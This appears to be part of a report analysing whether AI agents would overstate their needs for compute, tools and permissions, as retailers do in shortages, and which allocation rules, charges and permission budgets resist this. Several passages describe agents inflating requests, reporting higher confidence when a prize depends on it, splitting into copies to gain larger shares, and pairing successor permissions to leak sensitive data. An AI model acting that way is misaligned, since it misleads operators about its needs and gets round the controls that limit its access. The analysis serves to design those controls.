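Reviewers could focus on the requests that matter most, and to some extent they already do. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69 percent of software practitioners said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system called *elastic least privilege*, which automates this kind of resistance and combines it with expiring, step-by-step access. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others from a range that its owner has approved in advance. Each loan expires after a set time, and the agent can return it sooner. While it holds borrowed access, it pays from a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is

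s × (the sum of r × w over all borrowed permissions)

The power of a permission, w, might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The surcharge r starts at 1, rises with each recent request and then fades. The multiplier s grows as the agent approaches a combination that the organisation has banned. One banned combination is reading untrusted text, seeing sensitive data and being able to change things or send them outside, all in one session. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third.

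Suppose an agent has been reading public comments, which count as untrusted text, and has to repair some public code. Borrowing permission to read the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change it doubles s and raises the cost to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent spends six minutes finding the fault before it asks to make changes, the last six minutes cost 14 units each, including the surcharge, and the total is 93 units. Holding both permissions for all 12 minutes would have cost 144.

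The budget thus gives the agent a version of the newsvendor's h, a penalty for holding access it doesn't need. The surcharge slightly weakens this penalty, because one large request uses less of the budget than two small ones made in quick succession. If the agent could find the fault in less than about a minute, it would save budget by borrowing both permissions at once.

If the system controls every route by which the agent can act, the budget limits how much power the agent can borrow and for how long, however it behaves. As Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note, any metered budget would set such a limit, so the prices help only if agents respond to them. An agent has no inherent reason to save, and the worked example comes from an illustrative simulation, not a test with real agents. The closest evidence is the label experiment, in which visible costs mostly changed the order in which agents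 tried their tools. Nobody seems to have tested the same costs with an enforced budget.

Such a budget would also make access scarce. An agent and its helpers share the budget, so one helper's borrowing can leave too little for another. A helper that expects the budget to run out has a reason to borrow early, as the supermarkets did when the warehouse ran low.

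## Whether the supply-chain model carries over to AI agents

The case for expecting AI agents to behave like retailers in a shortage rests on six premises:

1. The resource is limited.
2. The agent knows its need better than the allocator does.
3. The agent's share rises with its report.
4. The agent gains from a larger share.
5. An excessive request costs the agent little.
6. The agent acts on this incentive, or training has made it behave as if it did.

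If all six are true, the agent will overstate its need. If any is false, the agent may still ask for too much out of habit or misjudgement, but shortage gaming becomes an unlikely explanation, and a rule designed to prevent it may not help.

### Scarcity when an operator can rent more

An operator that runs short of processors can often rent more within minutes, while a memory maker needs at least two years to build new capacity. If the operator always rents enough, it never has to cut a request, so agents gain nothing by inflating one.

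But rented processors cost money, so operators set budgets, and a budget makes compute scarce even when the cloud provider has plenty. Agents also add to demand, because an operator can start a hundred more in an afternoon and each needs processors. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that an agent's skill may be easy to copy while compute, time, access and verification remain scarce. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for compute. It is weak for most permissions, because giving one agent access to a file takes nothing from another.

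### How private an agent's need is

An AI agent's need is much less private than a retailer's. The agent's operator can log everything the agent used. The operator can also run the same task again with 20, 40 or 60 units and see whether the result improves, whereas a manufacturer can't repeat a week of sales with a different amount of stock in the shop.

But reruns use up the same scarce supply. Trying one task at each of those three sizes takes 120 units, more than the 90 the operator has to divide. Even then, one run at each size wouldn't be conclusive, because use varies so much between attempts at the same task. Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, describe a similar problem on a smaller scale. Valuing a token exactly would require comparing the results with and without it, which usually takes too much computation while a model is serving users. Reruns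 make more sense for a task that recurs every night, because the operator can reuse what it learns.

On an unfamiliar task, the agent may discover something the operator doesn't know, such as that half the files are in an obsolete format, but finding this out uses tokens. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task. The number of tokens needed also depends on the model. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5, so an operator that switches models can't rely on its old records.

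The agent therefore has little more information than the allocator about routine tasks, and neither may have much about new ones. This makes the agent's requests less informative, but it doesn't stop the agent from inflating them. If the agent expects the allocator to halve its request, it can double its estimate even when that estimate is poor.

### Whether a larger request brings a larger share

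The operator can make the third premise false. Under an equal split, requests don't affect anyone's share, and under the uniform rule, an agent already limited by the cap gains nothing by asking for more.

However, a person or another model decides many requests case by case instead of applying a fixed rule, such as when an agent asks for more time to run its tests. Even if the size of the request doesn't affect the decision, the agent can't know that. A truthful rule works only if requesters know about it, so an operator that adopts one should explain it in the agents' instructions.

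### Shared and individual rewards

Retailers compete because each keeps its own profit, but agents that work for one operator may have no such conflict. *Team theory*, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in the 1950s and 1960s, studies people who have different information but share a goal. Members of such a team may struggle to coordinate, but they have no reason to deceive each other.

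To see the difference, suppose the three requesters that need 20, 40 and 60 units are agents. Their operator shares 90 units in proportion to their requests, and an agent that is s units short of its need n loses 1.5s²/n, as the shops did earlier.

| Largest agent's request | Shares | Its own loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 15, 30, 45 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 120 | 10, 20, 60 | 0 | 22.5 |

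The largest agent gains 5.6 by exaggerating if the operator scores each agent on its own result, but the same exaggeration makes its score 11.3 worse if the operator scores all three on the total. Honest agents with a shared reward can then use the proportional rule, which gives the lowest total loss here, without the distortion that makes it a poor choice for competitors.

A shared reward doesn't guarantee honest requests. If the other two agents habitually double theirs, the largest agent gets only 30 units when it honestly requests 60, and the total loss rises to 22.5. Doubling its own request restores the best division, so an agent that cares only about the team should exaggerate too. The allocator could then no longer tell from the requests how much the team needs.

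Shared rewards are also hard to train with. When a hundred agents receive one score, it is hard to tell from that score whether any one of them asked for a sensible amount. A developer may therefore train agents on individual tasks and later put them to work together. Their instructions would then describe a common goal, but their habits would come from individual scores. Agents that belong to different companies usually have no common reward. The fourth premise is strongest for those agents and weakest for a team that a single operator has trained together.

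### Needs without a natural limit

The fourth premise can also be true of an agent that has no fixed need. A shop that needs 60 units is worse off with 80, but an agent can often use more compute to make its answer slightly better, so it may have no best amount to report.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model the accuracy that a language model reaches with x tokens as

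q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy the model can approach and k measures how quickly it gets there. Accuracy always rises with x, but ever more slowly. If each percentage point is worth 1 to the agent and each unit of tokens costs it c, the best number of tokens is

x* = (1/k) ln(Mk/c)

Suppose M is 80 percent and k is 0.05 per thousand tokens. The agent's best amount then depends heavily on the price:

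| Cost per thousand tokens | Best number of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 74,000 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 120,000 | 79.8% |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 80% |

Each tenfold price cut adds about 46,000 tokens to the agent's best amount, although the last cut in the table improves accuracy by less than two points. At a price of zero, more tokens are always better for the agent. Its preferences are then no longer single-peaked, and it has no true need that an allocation rule could elicit.

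If agents always want more, the operator's choice among the usual rules hardly matters. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes a 2012 result by Ashlagi and colleagues about creditors, who also always want more. If creditors lose nothing by making false claims and all face the same limit on claim size, then any efficient rule that treats equal claims equally and never gives more to a creditor with a smaller claim leads to the same equilibrium. Everyone gets an equal share, or the limit if that is smaller. With 90 units and a limit of 90, three agents would each get 30 under the proportional, linear or uniform rule.

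The operator can restore a best amount by putting a price on tokens. In the example, a price of 1 means the agent should stop once another thousand tokens would add less than one percentage point of accuracy. The agent's need is then 28,000 tokens, which depends on the operator's priorities as well as the task. The price also has to match the agent's share of the value of its accuracy. If the agent is charged the full price but receives only half that value, it will use about 14,000 tokens and stop at 40 percent accuracy.

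A price doesn't always give an agent single-peaked preferences. Sreenivas and Larson note that a reasoning model working on a complex task may go through a "burn-in" period, spending tokens before it can answer anything. If the first 10,000 tokens in the example achieve nothing, an agent that pays 1 per thousand would rather have none than any amount below about 13,800. If it is offered a cap of 12,000, it does best to claim that it needs nothing.

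Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, assume only that each requester has one best amount, and let its preferences rise and fall in any way on either side of that amount. They prove that no rule can then be efficient, truthful and at least as good for everyone as an equal split. Their proof covers every possible pattern of preferences, but an operator usually knows roughly where the burn-in ends and can avoid the problem by refusing to hand out amounts too small to be useful.

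More compute also stops helping sooner than the smooth curve implies. Bai and colleagues compared eight models, which generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens. These agents apparently couldn't tell that further work was pointless, so an operator who asked how much more they needed would have learned little, even from honest answers.

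### What an excessive request costs

The fifth premise is true by default because the operator normally pays for an idle processor, but the operator can change that by charging for requests.

Zumer and colleagues work out how large the charges on claims must be to keep requesters honest when they always want more. They set one charge for each unit a requester is entitled to and another for each unit it claims falsely. In a bankruptcy, the first might be a lawyer's fee for proving the claim, and the second might also include a penalty for fraud. The charge on a true unit can't exceed the smallest possible gain from claiming one more unit, and the charge on a false unit must be at least as large as the largest possible gain.

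The uniform rule does badly on this test. Each extra unit claimed brings one more unit up to the cap and nothing beyond it. True claims must therefore carry no penalty, and the penalty for falsely claiming a unit must be at least the unit's value. The proportional rule has the same requirements.

With two requesters, an alternative from the Talmud, the *contested garment rule*, keeps honesty best over a much wider range of charges. Suppose they claim 60 and 80 of 90 units. The first concedes the 30 units it doesn't claim, and the second concedes 10. They split the remaining 50 equally, so the first gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the second gets 30 + 25 = 55. Each extra unit claimed brings exactly half a unit. Honesty is strictly best whenever the charge for claiming a unit is less than half the unit's value if the claim is true and more than half if it is false. Zumer and colleagues prove that no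 other rule in a broad class keeps honesty best over a wider range of charges. For N requesters, the equivalent rule allows a charge of up to 1/N of a unit's value on true units and requires at least 1 − 1/N on false ones.

An operator could approximate this by charging agents a little for the hours they use and much more for the hours they leave idle. But an agent can avoid the higher charge by running worthless work on processors it doesn't need. In the model, every unit has the same value, as money does to a creditor, whereas an agent's last thousand tokens may be worth almost nothing. Charges affect an agent's behavior only if its training or instructions make it respond to them.

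### Honest models and trained habits

Developers train many models to be honest, so an agent might report its need truthfully even when exaggerating would get it a larger allocation. But in the experiments on stated confidence, models reported higher confidence when a prize depended on it, which suggests that truthful reporting can't be assumed. Nobody seems to have tested whether honesty training changes how much compute a model asks for.

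Even an honest agent could ask for too much, because a request isn't a statement of fact. An agent that expects a job to take three hours would be lying if it said the job would take eight, but "please allocate eight hours" is neither true nor false. An operator that wants to rely on an agent's honesty should ask a question that has a right answer, such as how likely the job is to finish within three hours, and work out the allocation itself. The operator can then compare the agent's answers with its logs over many jobs.

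An agent can also learn to inflate requests without any intention to deceive. Suppose a developer rewards agents only for finishing their tasks, and trains them on a busy cluster that divides computing hours in proportion to requests. Runs in which an agent happens to ask for more will succeed more often, so training reinforces large requests, even if the model has no information about competing agents. If each run instead gets a fixed number of hours, asking for more doesn't affect success, so training doesn't reinforce it.

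The sixth premise thus depends on the model's training as well as its current incentives. An agent trained on the busy cluster might keep inflating its requests after its operator adopts a truthful rule.

### Agents that can split

Supply-chain models take the list of requesters as given. A retailer that wanted to pass for two would need a second company with its own accounts, but an agent can start a copy of itself in seconds, often for good reasons. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

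A requester can get more under the uniform rule by posing as several requesters. When 90 units are divided among requesters that need 20, 40 and 60, the largest receives the cap of 35. If it applies as two requesters that need 30 each, the cap falls to about 23.3, and the two receive about 46.7 in total.

| Largest requester applies as | Cap | It receives in total | The other two receive |
|---|---|---|---|
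| 1 requester needing 60 | 35 | 35 | 20, 35 |
| 2 needing 30 each | 23.3 | 46.7 | 20, 23.3 |
| 3 needing 20 each | 18 | 54 | 18, 18 |
| 4 needing 15 each | 15 | 60 | 15, 15 |

With four identities, the agent gets everything it needs and leaves less for the others. Its four requests add up to its real need of 60, so an audit of the total would find no exaggeration.

If the other requesters also split into multiple identities, the contest resembles the one under the proportional rule. Once every identity asks for at least the cap, all identities receive the same amount, so a requester's share is proportional to the number of identities it has. Requesters then add identities the way retailers inflate orders, with no natural limit. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) states the same relationship for any system that gives each agent an equal share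 regardless of who controls it. In such a system, an owner with nine of the ten agents gets 90 percent of the capacity.

In what computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*, one participant creates several identities. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no requester can gain by using more than one identity. A truthful rule is not necessarily false-name-proof, because the classical theory treats every identity as a separate participant, as *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) explains.

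Under the proportional rule, by contrast, the largest requester gets 45 units whether it applies as one or as two. Under the linear rule, splitting reduces its total from 50 to 45, because each identity loses the same number of units. But the two smaller requesters gain by merging under the linear rule, getting 45 units instead of 40 in total. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) studies a family of rules that includes all three and shows that only the proportional rule resists both splitting and merging.

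But the proportional rule also gives the strongest incentive to inflate orders. No rule avoids this conflict entirely. The uniform rule is the only truthful, efficient and anonymous rule for single-peaked preferences, and it rewards splitting, so no rule with all three properties is also false-name-proof. *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting* (Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues) reports a similar result for dividing a cake whose parts people value differently. Even with randomization, no false-name-proof method can be efficient and also ensure that nobody prefers someone else's piece.

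### Giving shares to owners instead of agents

To remove the gain from splitting, the allocator has to stop treating every identity alike. It can add up the requests of all agents that belong to one owner and apply the uniform rule to the totals. The owners then receive 20, 35 and 35 however many agents they run, and each divides its share among its own agents. Fernandez proposes a simpler version that gives every owner the same fixed quota. This also removes the gain from splitting, but with quotas of 30, the owner that needs only 20 would leave 10 units unused.

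The allocator must be able to hold the owner accountable by charging it or restricting its future access. Otherwise the owner could misuse one name, abandon it and return under another.

A company can easily tell who owns the agents on its own cluster because it issues their accounts, but ownership is much harder to establish on an open network. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person. Systems that check whether an account belongs to a distinct human rely on biometrics or social connections, which agents don't have. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that agents counted as distinct really are.

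Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. An A-corp could hold property such as compute, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate that traces back to its owners. An allocator would still need to group A-corps by owner, since one person could presumably found several.

If the allocator can't identify owners, it can base shares on something a requester can't increase by copying itself, such as payment. When capacity is proportional to payment, a requester that splits its payment between two copies receives the same total. Alternatively, the allocator can charge for every identity. In the 90-unit example, the largest requester gains at most 11.7 units from each extra identity, so a charge worth more than that would stop it from splitting. The charge would also discourage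 agents from starting helpers for legitimate reasons.

Grouping by owner doesn't help when all the agents belong to one operator. The operator can instead give each task or customer a share and require agents to divide it with any copies they start. Without this rule, copying an agent can multiply its budget, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. If an agent may spend 100 units and the system gives each of two successors the same permission, together they can spend 200. Under their protocol, the successors' combined budgets can't exceed what the original has left. An agent that has spent 40 of its 100 units can pass on only 60, and going back to an earlier version of its software doesn't restore the 40.

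Copying is risky for permissions too, even when nothing is scarce. In another of Zhu and Wang's examples, one successor keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send data outside. Each looks safe alone, but together they could leak the data. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore checks the complete action, including where the data came from and where it is going. It works only if every such action passes through a checkpoint that the agents can't bypass.

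The operator decides whether a copy of an agent counts as a new requester. Gurney and Morstatter simulate a market in which agents copy their planning skill, and run it under three sets of rules. A copy is an independent supplier under the first, extra capacity that its owner licenses under the second, and a successor that shares the original's duties under the third. The agents do the same work each time, but there are 40 participants under the first and third sets of rules and 24 under the second. The simulation doesn't test incentives, but an allocator that gave each participant an equal share would reward copying under the first and third sets of rules and not under the second.

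### Compute, tools and permissions

The premises hold to different degrees for the three kinds of resource agents request. The table assumes that the operator scores agents individually. If the agents instead share a reward and report honestly, the proportional rule may be better for compute.

| | Compute | Tools | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited? | Yes | Only if licences or calls are capped | Rarely, unless risk or review time is rationed |
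| 2. Agent knows its need better? | Sometimes, on unfamiliar tasks | Partly, as need depends on its plan | Partly, as need depends on its plan |
| 3. Asking for more brings more? | Depends on the rule | Usually | Usually, if reviewers approve most requests |
| 4. Agent gains from more? | Yes, by ever smaller amounts | If the tool might help | If a missing permission could stop the task |
| 5. Excess costs it little? | Yes, unless the operator charges | Yes | Yes, as the user bears the risk |
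| 6. Agent acts on the incentive? | Not directly tested | Not directly tested | Not directly tested |
| Kind of rule that fits | Uniform rule across owners or tasks, with a charge for unused units | A standard set for each task, and timed turns for capped tools | A check of each request against the task, with access that expires and that copies can't multiply |
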